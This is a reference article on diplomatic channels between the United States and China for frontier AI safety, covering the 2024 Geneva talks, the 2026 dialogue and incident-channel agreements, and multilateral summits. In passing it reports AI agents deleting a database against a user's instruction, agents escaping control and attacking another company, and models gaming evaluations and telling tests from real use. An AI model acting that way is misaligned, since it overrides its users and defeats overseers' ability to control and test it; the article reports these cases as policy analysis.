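# Dialogues on Frontier AI Safety Between Major Powers: Which Channels Exist, Which Are Missing and What Could Fill the Gaps

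## What counts as a dialogue on frontier AI safety

Dialogues on frontier AI safety are talks in which people from major powers, above all the United States and China, discuss how to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI. Diplomats and ministers hold some of these talks, while scientists, retired officials and company staff, who speak only for themselves, hold others. In November 2023 the American and Chinese governments joined more than two dozen others at a summit in England and signed the Bletchley Declaration, a shared description of the problem that lists "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control" as possible sources of substantial risk from frontier AI.

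Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by officials and leading scientists and found people in both the United States and China who fear AI systems that escape human control. Because they searched for such statements, their collection shows that prominent people hold these fears, but not how many do.

### Frontier AI and its severe risks

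Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer. A program that only reads X-rays is not general-purpose, however good it is.

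Frontier AI has no fixed boundary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a Chinese-led group with a co-lead at the University of Cambridge, defines it by capability, with no threshold for model size or computing power. The definition also takes into account the tools and permissions a model has. A model that answers questions in a chat window may raise no special concern, but the same model does raise special concern when it has free access to a company's servers. An agreement between two governments to talk about frontier AI therefore doesn't settle which systems they will discuss.

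Frontier AI safety means preventing severe harm from frontier AI models, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control.

In an accident, a system fails at a task that someone gave it in good faith. The World Internet Conference group cites a July 2025 case in which an AI agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database, even though the user had asked it to pause changes. (An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) The damage stayed within one company, but a similar failure would concern governments if the agent were running part of a payment system or a power grid.

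Misuse means that a person, group or state uses a capable model to cause harm. Cyberattacks and biological attacks are the forms that come up most often in talks on severe risk. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill that both attackers and defenders can use. Several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

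Loss of control is the most disputed of these risks. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes a milder case from July 2026, in which AI agents at the American developer OpenAI escaped the company's control and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face fended off the attack with real effort, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Bengio and colleagues had judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked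 the abilities for loss of control as they define it. The July attack does not overturn that judgement, because people were able to stop the agents.

### Military AI and general AI governance

Two other subjects are often called AI safety. The first is military AI, which covers weapons that select their own targets, AI in battlefield planning and the place of AI in nuclear command. The World Internet Conference group calls military uses an important part of AI safety governance but leaves them out of its study. The United States and China made a similar distinction when they agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and listed faster work on military crisis communications as a separate item, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

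Military AI and frontier AI safety overlap. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both armies and criminal gangs, and a government may at first suspect a rival state when a runaway agent attacks its networks. One workable approach is to sort topics by the question under discussion. Whether a machine may take part in a decision to launch missiles is a military question, while whether a model that anyone can rent will help a user design a pathogen is a frontier safety question, and would be even if neither country had an army.

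General AI governance is broader still, covering trade, economic development, access to the technology, privacy, bias and ethics. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative falls mostly in this category. It calls for making AI available under open-source terms and for every country to share in the benefits, although it also calls for testing based on levels of risk. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 assessment to focus on frontier risks, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

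The word "safety" is broad enough to cause practical problems. Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, argues that people at broad summits talk past one another, since some mean catastrophe and others mean inequality or transparency, and that an unfocused agenda leads to shallow engagement. He proposes adding specialised talks, on fairness and privacy as much as on catastrophe. Chinese usage also covers political content. In security requirements for generative AI translated by Wasil and Durgin, China's cybersecurity standards committee tells companies to be cautious with any model that can deceive people or copy itself, and also lists content that "violates core Socialist values" as a main security risk. A government can therefore truthfully report that it is discussing AI safety with a rival even if nobody has mentioned a severe risk.

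### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, and the participants hold office, follow instructions and can commit their states. Track 2 talks involve only non-officials, such as professors, former ministers and company researchers. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track 2" in 1981 for unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join outside experts in a private capacity.

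An official in a Track 1 meeting speaks for a government, so the official's promises are valuable but casual remarks are risky. People in unofficial meetings can try out ideas off the record, but they cannot make promises on behalf of a state. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), which convenes such meetings, uses them to address problems that governments will not or cannot take up officially. NCAFP's *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy* cites William Perry, a former US defence secretary, for the view that Track 2 exists to fill the gap in the official dialogue.

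The labels can be hard to apply in practice because some participants who hold no government office speak under something close to instructions from their government, and outsiders may be unable to tell.

### A working test for a dedicated channel

Many meetings touch on AI risk, and a list of them all would make the subject look better served than it is. Diplomacy has no standard definition of a channel devoted to frontier risk, so the test below is this reference's own. A dedicated channel meets three conditions:

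- Both the United States and China take part, or another pair of major powers does, such as China and the United Kingdom.
- Severe risk from frontier AI is the main agenda.
- The exchange recurs between named counterparts.

Talks on any track can qualify. The agenda condition excludes forums that give severe risk only one session in twenty. The condition about counterparts matters because an official who receives an alarming message has to judge the sender, and a single meeting provides little basis for doing so.

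In a hypothetical forum, the head of an American testing institute and her counterpart in Beijing meet every spring and autumn, each bringing the same five specialists every time. They compare methods for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, and they discuss how to shut down an agent that has copied itself to other machines. This forum counts as a dialogue on frontier AI safety, even if it never produces a signed text.

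Another invented example is the World Summit on Responsible AI. Ninety governments attend each year, including those of the United States and China, and each sends whichever minister is available. The delegates spend three days discussing jobs, copyright and poorer countries' access to computer chips, with one afternoon panel on catastrophic risk. The summit meets the first condition because both powers take part, but it fails the other two. It may still do a lot of good, and two ministers may have a useful conversation there, but neither will know whom to call when something goes wrong later.

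Real dialogues can be harder to classify. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits, according to *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency, Xinhua. An agenda that broad may or may not meet the second condition.

### Five things a channel can do

A channel that passes the test may still do very little. Its possible functions run roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

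1. Share views on which risks are serious.
2. Share methods for making AI safer.
3. Warn the other side of incidents.
4. Agree limits on what either side will build or do.
5. Verify that both sides keep to the limits.

Sharing views is the least demanding kind of dialogue. Each side explains which dangers it takes seriously and how it thinks they could arise. *Topics for Track IIs*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists subjects that unofficial US-China talks could cover without giving away sensitive information. It recommends discussing how catastrophic accidents or misuse could happen.

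Sharing methods means passing on techniques that the other side can use. The IAPS list includes detecting when an AI system behaves abnormally. The institute would limit such exchanges to techniques that do little to make AI more powerful. Sharing methods is harder than comparing opinions because a good test of a dangerous ability can teach the other side something about that ability.

A warning is harder for a government to give, because it has to speak quickly, before it knows all the facts, and perhaps about its own failure. It also has to know about the event. The World Internet Conference group examined 24 countries, using public information up to August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. A government without such arrangements may have no information to share abroad. The two sides also need a notification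 threshold, an agreed test for when an event is serious enough to report. IAPS does not include incident warnings among its topics, which is understandable because its list is for private citizens.

Each side has to give something up to agree on limits. In 2023, scientists from both countries, meeting in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, recommended "clear red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them. Scientists can draft such lines, but only governments can bind their countries to them, and governments would have to define the lines well enough to know when someone had crossed one.

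Verification means checking a promise against evidence instead of relying on trust alone. It comes last because it requires everything a limit requires, plus access to the other side's systems or records. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so an inspector could run an honest test and still miss a dangerous ability. The World Internet Conference group treats verification and incident reporting as separate tasks for international cooperation, which is sensible because two governments could warn each other of accidents for years without opening a laboratory to inspection.

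The order reflects difficulty, and governments need not follow it. Two governments might set up a warning line before their scientists had exchanged any methods, or declare a limit that neither could verify.

### Which powers, and why the US-China pair dominates

"Major powers" here means first the United States and China, then other states and blocs whose choices could noticeably change how the world handles frontier AI. The United Kingdom has a government institute that tests advanced models. The European Union has a law that regulates AI by level of risk. India hosted the 2026 global AI summit. Russia's influence comes more from its nuclear arsenal and permanent seat on the UN Security Council than from its AI industry.

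The United States and China dominate because their developers build most of the leading models. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. South Korea comes third with 5. Canada, France and the United Kingdom have one each, as does Hong Kong, which the survey lists separately. The figures come from a hand-picked database, and a model with authors in two countries can count twice, but no plausible correction would close the gap between the top two countries and the rest.

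The gap between the two leaders depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes a closer race, in which American and Chinese models have traded first place in performance rankings several times since early 2025 and the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. More recent reports fall between the two. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put the Chinese lag at a few months in July 2026. The Decoder reports that the British institute has estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models, which anyone can download, down from six to ten months at the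 start of 2025.

Because Chinese models trail American ones by months, a dangerous ability that an American company finds in its newest model may well appear in a Chinese model within the year, and people elsewhere may be able to download that model. Washington and Beijing therefore face much the same risks in quick succession, and a limit that bound only one of them would not cover a large share of the world's leading developers.

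## The government channel between the United States and China

US and Chinese officials have seldom met to discuss the risks of frontier AI. They held one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed the subject again only in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. Days after the New York talks, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious events involving AI systems. They promised the next round of the dialogue for November. As of 6 December 2026, no report had appeared in English or Chinese that the round had taken place.

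### San Francisco and Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks after the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration. The first talks between the governments took place six months later.

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission and its internet regulator took part in supporting roles, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* in the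 newsletter Geopolitechs.

Geopolitechs infers from these line-ups that the two sides wanted different things. China sent diplomats who manage relations with the United States and gave a secondary role to the agencies that usually negotiate on AI. This suggests that China hoped the talks would steady the overall relationship, much as earlier climate talks had. The United States sent specialists in technology and national security, which suggests an interest in the risks themselves. Job titles are weak evidence of what a government wants, and the State Department also manages foreign relations, but the inference fits what each delegation chose to raise.

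The Americans brought up the misuse of AI, including by China. They gave no public details, but Geopolitechs supposes they meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese delegation objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI sector, such as export controls on AI chips, so the safety meeting was partly about trade and technology policy.

The two sides also disagreed about who should write international rules on AI. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role, with standards based on broad consensus. The American delegation didn't endorse that and preferred to talk about building a global consensus, without committing to rules or standards.

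The Americans afterwards called the Geneva meeting on AI risk "candid and constructive", and the Chinese account was similar. But the delegations issued no joint statement and announced no shared project or rules. That is a modest result even for a first meeting, although neither government had promised more. The larger weakness showed only later, when no second meeting followed. A single meeting can't be a dedicated channel, because officials have to meet repeatedly to become regular counterparts.

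### The nuclear statement and the two-year gap

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in November 2024, at the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. They affirmed there that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time American and Chinese leaders had formally agreed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike.

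The statement is the two governments' clearest joint commitment on AI, but it concerns military AI, not frontier AI safety. It also came without any means of verification, and neither government can look inside the other's nuclear command system to see what part software plays there.

The Geneva meeting's contribution to the statement is uncertain. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the meeting with producing it. Geopolitechs says the meeting had no concrete outcomes and does not link it to the statement. A connection is plausible, since officials who had discussed AI risk in May would be better placed to agree on a sentence about it in November. But the leaders' staffs could have negotiated that sentence without the Geneva meeting.

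Some Chinese scholars see the statement as a base for further agreements. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whose proposals aisafetychina summarises, wants to extend it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia. He also wants Washington and Beijing to work out detailed ways to assess and control the risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree which uses to prohibit. Agreeing on specific uses is much harder than affirming human control in general terms, because AI might sort sensor data or draft options for a commander long before anyone decides to launch.

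The two governments agreed to hold a second round of the Geneva talks but never did. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, many observers expected him to restart the talks. Geopolitechs describes his administration as lukewarm and says that negotiations touching on AI dealt mostly with chips and computing power.

In public, Chinese figures showed more interest than American ones in reviving the talks. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for a return to Track 1 talks on AI. In February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither could commit the government, but people in such positions rarely press abroad for a policy that their government firmly opposes.

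### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The first official word of an AI dialogue came on 19 May, when Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, told a reporter who asked that the two presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue on it between their governments. He gave no date, agenda or names.

The White House issued no matching announcement at the time, and confirmation from the American side came only through television interviews. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that neither government's written account of the summit explicitly mentioned competition over technology.

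Trump's Fox News interview left his position unclear. He said that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, meaning limits to keep AI from going badly wrong. He said it was hard to propose guardrails to a competing country, but that he wanted some anyway. He spent most of his answer on the American lead.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and that they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This is a concern about proliferation, the spread of the knowledge or systems needed to do harm. Bessent pointed to a sharp jump in ability with Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. He also said that American companies' cooperation with their own government had so far been entirely voluntary.

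Bessent listed the planned AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment. But the two governments had not publicly agreed on what the AI talks would cover, and Bessent described them more narrowly than China did. Guo had spoken of developing and governing AI for the good of humanity, which could cover almost anything. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which fits safety testing better than keeping models away from criminals.

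That month, two Chinese scholars called for the governments to communicate about AI incidents. They did not speak for Beijing, but the governments agreed to a channel for incidents four months later. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects on which both countries face the same risk, such as methods for evaluating AI safety. She warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and proposed ways for the governments to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also asked for incident reporting and early warning, provided that exchanges ran both ways. She wrote that China would not accept being absorbed into rules that the United States had written alone.

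Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, or by the middle of July, but Chinese officials did not confirm that timetable. The two sides did not discuss AI until September.

### New York, September 2026

The first hint of movement came on 7 September, when Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was asked about reports that AI talks might take place within weeks. She said only that the two sides were in communication on AI (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*, Xinhua).

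On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit later that week. They discussed a communication channel for concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the channel was Bessent's main AI topic. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

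Four days later, Chinese commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong said that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). His full phrase shows that he meant the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, as the Geneva meeting had taken place more than two years earlier. Still, his wording suggests that the ministry regarded the New York talks as a new start rather than the second round of Geneva.

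Unlike Geneva, the trade mechanism had two officials, Bessent and He Lifeng, who knew each other, met repeatedly and were senior enough to put a proposal before their presidents within days. But AI shared the round's agenda with tariff reductions, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. Global Times gives AI one sentence in its account of the ministry's briefing and does not report how long the officials discussed it or whether any AI specialists were present.

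Using the trade talks also changed which agencies were in charge. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department met with the Chinese foreign ministry. In 2026 the Treasury led for the United States, and the commerce ministry spoke for China.

### The two September texts

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening the White House released a fact sheet on the results of the visit, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes the AI passages from both.

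| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| State of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
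| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The passages match so closely that officials almost certainly worked from a common draft. That alone was progress from May, when China announced a dialogue and the White House published nothing.

The most visible difference is the name for the technology. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for what others call AI, and it does not imply a system beyond human ability. According to Berkowitz, the White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably has no practical effect on the talks, since both sides know which technology they mean, but it shows the risk of relying on one government's account of what both have accepted.

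The dates in the two texts differ by one word, so a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Under either version, the two sides should have met by the end of November. Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers to the next round, so the governments seem to count the New York talks as the first session.

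Neither passage specifies which officials or agencies would run the dialogue or how often they would meet. The passages on the incident channel give just as little detail. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Without a notification threshold, an official in Washington who learns that an AI agent has broken into a hospital network has no agreed basis for deciding whether to call Beijing. The governments announced only an intention to build the channel, which some people had likened to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, and it remained unclear whether officials would use it or believe what they were told through it.

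The September agreement certainly meets one condition of the working test for a dedicated channel, since both powers take part. Severe risk could become the main agenda, but the phrase "risks and benefits" also allows for talks about medicine or trade. The agreement provides for at least one more exchange, but the public still doesn't know who will talk to whom. Neither AI passage mentions non-state actors, Bessent's main concern in May.

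The two leaders supported the agreement to different degrees. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a Manila Times report reprinted by ChinaTechNews. Trump also said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. That position allowed little more than an exchange of views and a warning line, since neither would slow American companies down.

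### Preparing for November

Chinese officials said little about the next round. On 28 September Guo Jiakun said that China was ready to keep communicating with the United States through the AI dialogue and other frameworks, and in the same answer he stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning advised the reporter to ask the competent Chinese authority, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Spokespeople often deflect questions this way, but her answer fits the change since Geneva, because in 2024 the foreign ministry would itself have been the authority to ask.

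The fullest Chinese description of what the November round might cover came from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with ties to China's state broadcaster. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reports, citing people close to the Chinese negotiators, that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November. This would explain why the September texts contain so little detail.

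Yuyuan Tantian suggested starting with a shared scale of risk. The two sides would have to agree on what makes a risk major and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They could then set rules for the incident channel on which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what follows if it fails to report. This order makes sense because a duty to report "serious" incidents means little until both sides define "serious" the same way. The demand for consequences goes well beyond the September texts, which contain no duty to report. These were a commentator's proposals, and neither government publicly adopted them.

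The commentary's remaining suggestion was to let more countries be heard. Chinese speakers had made this point at every stage. In Geneva, their delegation argued for the United Nations as the forum, and in May 2026 Cai wrote that global AI governance must not become a closed club. Wanting a wider forum doesn't prevent the two governments from talking, but discussing it could take up time in a meeting that already has plenty of bilateral business.

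On the American side, Bessent set out his expectations in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He stressed competition as well as cooperation and said that neither country should have illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In his prepared remarks, quoted in a reprint titled *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against risks that both countries face and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing new models before release and on making sure that people, not machines, have the final say. He also repeated that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

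Bessent's description was broader than his remarks in May. Keeping models out of the wrong hands is mostly a matter of security after a developer has built them, whereas testing before release means looking for dangerous abilities and requires specialists who can compare methods. If the two sides did exchange such methods, the dialogue would move from sharing views to sharing techniques, which is harder. However, Bessent was describing what he expected, and no Chinese official had publicly accepted that agenda.

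A week after the speech, no public statement had specified who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting that year's APEC summit. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent had said it would advance the AI dialogue.

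The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no date for the AI dialogue and no progress on the incident channel. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against the security risks of AI, and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for stronger cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

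The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which draws on Reuters. This would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to military force in general. That is a large step, because both countries have many more occasions to use AI in a naval patrol or a cyber operation than in a nuclear launch.

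One reason for caution about the American announcement in November is that Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions no such agreement, only Xi's general call for human control. This does not show that the American side invented the agreement. In May a Chinese spokesman had announced a dialogue that the White House did not confirm in writing, and that dialogue later turned out to be real. But until the Chinese government confirms the military commitment, its terms rest on Bessent's recollection.

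Another problem is that Bessent's wording shifted during the interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement. A drone that picks its own target in a border skirmish might break the first version but satisfy the other two. Governments relying on such a commitment would need to know which version they had accepted.

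The meeting produced less on frontier AI safety. No one announced an exchange of testing methods or a threshold for reporting incidents. Trump used the APEC gathering to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition does not rule out a bilateral arrangement, but it directly conflicts with the wider forum that Chinese officials had been requesting since Geneva.

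Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. In his CNBC interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were using. He insisted that this competition would not affect the military agreement. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group whom Ng interviewed, thought that the two governments might start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust.

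### The November round and the Miami summit

The November round had apparently not yet taken place when the leaders left Shenzhen. A caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article of 24 November by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, gives November as the date for the next dialogue. This suggests that Caixin's editors did not count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had raised a similar subject two weeks earlier, but he spoke only of sharing good practice, not of developers' obligations.

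November then ended without a public report of the round, and none had appeared by 6 December. The officials may have met privately, or one of the governments may have been slow to announce a meeting. The Board of Trade, which the two countries had set up after the May summit, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry made this public on 19 November. With a similar six-day delay, news of an AI meeting on 30 November would have appeared around 6 December. A meeting earlier in the month would probably have become public by then, unless the two sides had chosen to keep it quiet.

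Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. Officials have talked mostly about trade when discussing that meeting. The presidents may have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. As of 6 December, no public report had placed the AI dialogue or the incident channel on the agenda.

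## Other government channels and multilateral forums

Outside their bilateral talks, American and Chinese officials discuss AI at summits and at the United Nations. Each government also belongs to groups that leave the other out. As of early December 2026, none of these forums met all three conditions of the working test for a dedicated channel.

Read literally, that test would count two allies, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, as a pair of major powers. Allies have many other ways to talk, so the first column below covers only the United States and China.

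| Forum | US and China both take part | Severe risk is the main agenda | Recurs between named counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Yes | At the first two only | Roughly yearly, with changing hosts and delegates |
| Network of AI safety institutes | No, China is absent | Partly, through testing methods | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | Experts from both, in a personal capacity | One subject among many | Yes, until 2029 |
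| UN Global Dialogue | Yes | No | One more session, in May 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No, but China and Russia do | No | Too early to tell |
| G7 | No, China is absent | No | Yes |

### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government (2023) announced on the first day that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. The Brookings commentary *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the summit as a closed event focused on AI risks. Its agenda was closer to that of a dedicated channel than any later summit's, but the declaration set no limits and created no reporting requirements.

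The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, but the scientists writing it kept full control of the content. Officials in different countries can therefore use the same evidence in their discussions, but they still need a forum to hold them.

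The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, a week after the American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva. It produced two main political texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

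The ministers' statement went further on frontier risk. Its signatories promised to work on shared thresholds for when a model's abilities pose a severe danger unless someone takes precautions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The thresholds would cover models that help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and might also cover models that evade human oversight through deception. The law firm Freshfields noted that the signatories aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

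China took part in the Seoul talks but did not sign the ministers' statement, The Independent reported. A threshold for a model's abilities differs from a notification threshold, which concerns events, but both require governments to agree on what "severe" means. If China had joined the work on ability thresholds in 2024, the two governments might have had a starting point when they agreed on an incident channel in 2026.

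In Seoul, sixteen AI companies also pledged to test their models by attacking them, to protect their model weights and to publish, before the French summit, plans for handling severe risks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a civil society tracker that, after the deadline, listed six companies as having fully met the commitments, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short.

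The agenda changed in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French hosts called their meeting the AI Action Summit, and US Vice President J.D. Vance spoke of "hand-wringing about safety". China signed the final statement, but the United States did not, and neither did the United Kingdom, which had started the series.

At the fourth summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, the main subject had become how to spread the technology. India opened the event to 300,000 people, and Brookings likens it more to a trade show than to a policy conference. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not contain the word "risk". Its seven themes include energy efficiency, skills and access to computing resources. Only one concerns security, and under it governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of understanding "potential security aspects" better.

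This text drew the support that earlier ones lacked. The copy on the Indian embassy in Belgrade's website lists 87 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. India delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the result "another round of generic voluntary promises" and saw the American signature as evidence that the text suited AI companies.

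Brookings is more hopeful about the same signature, seeing it as a possible sign that Washington will accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The two readings are compatible because the declaration imposed no obligations on its signatories, so Washington could sign it without changing its position.

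Leading developers and Indian companies separately endorsed two voluntary commitments, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). As with the Seoul commitments, their value will depend on whether anyone checks compliance.

Across the four summits, the United States and China have both signed one declaration that describes frontier risk in general terms and another that does not address it. China did not sign the one text that called for governments to define severe risk. Each host sets its own agenda and governments choose their delegates separately for each summit, so officials have no fixed counterparts. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

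### The network of AI safety institutes

In 2024, governments that had set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit linked them in a network. The network has ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and does not include China.

The members dropped "safety" from the network's name after meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute had already dropped the word from its own name when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

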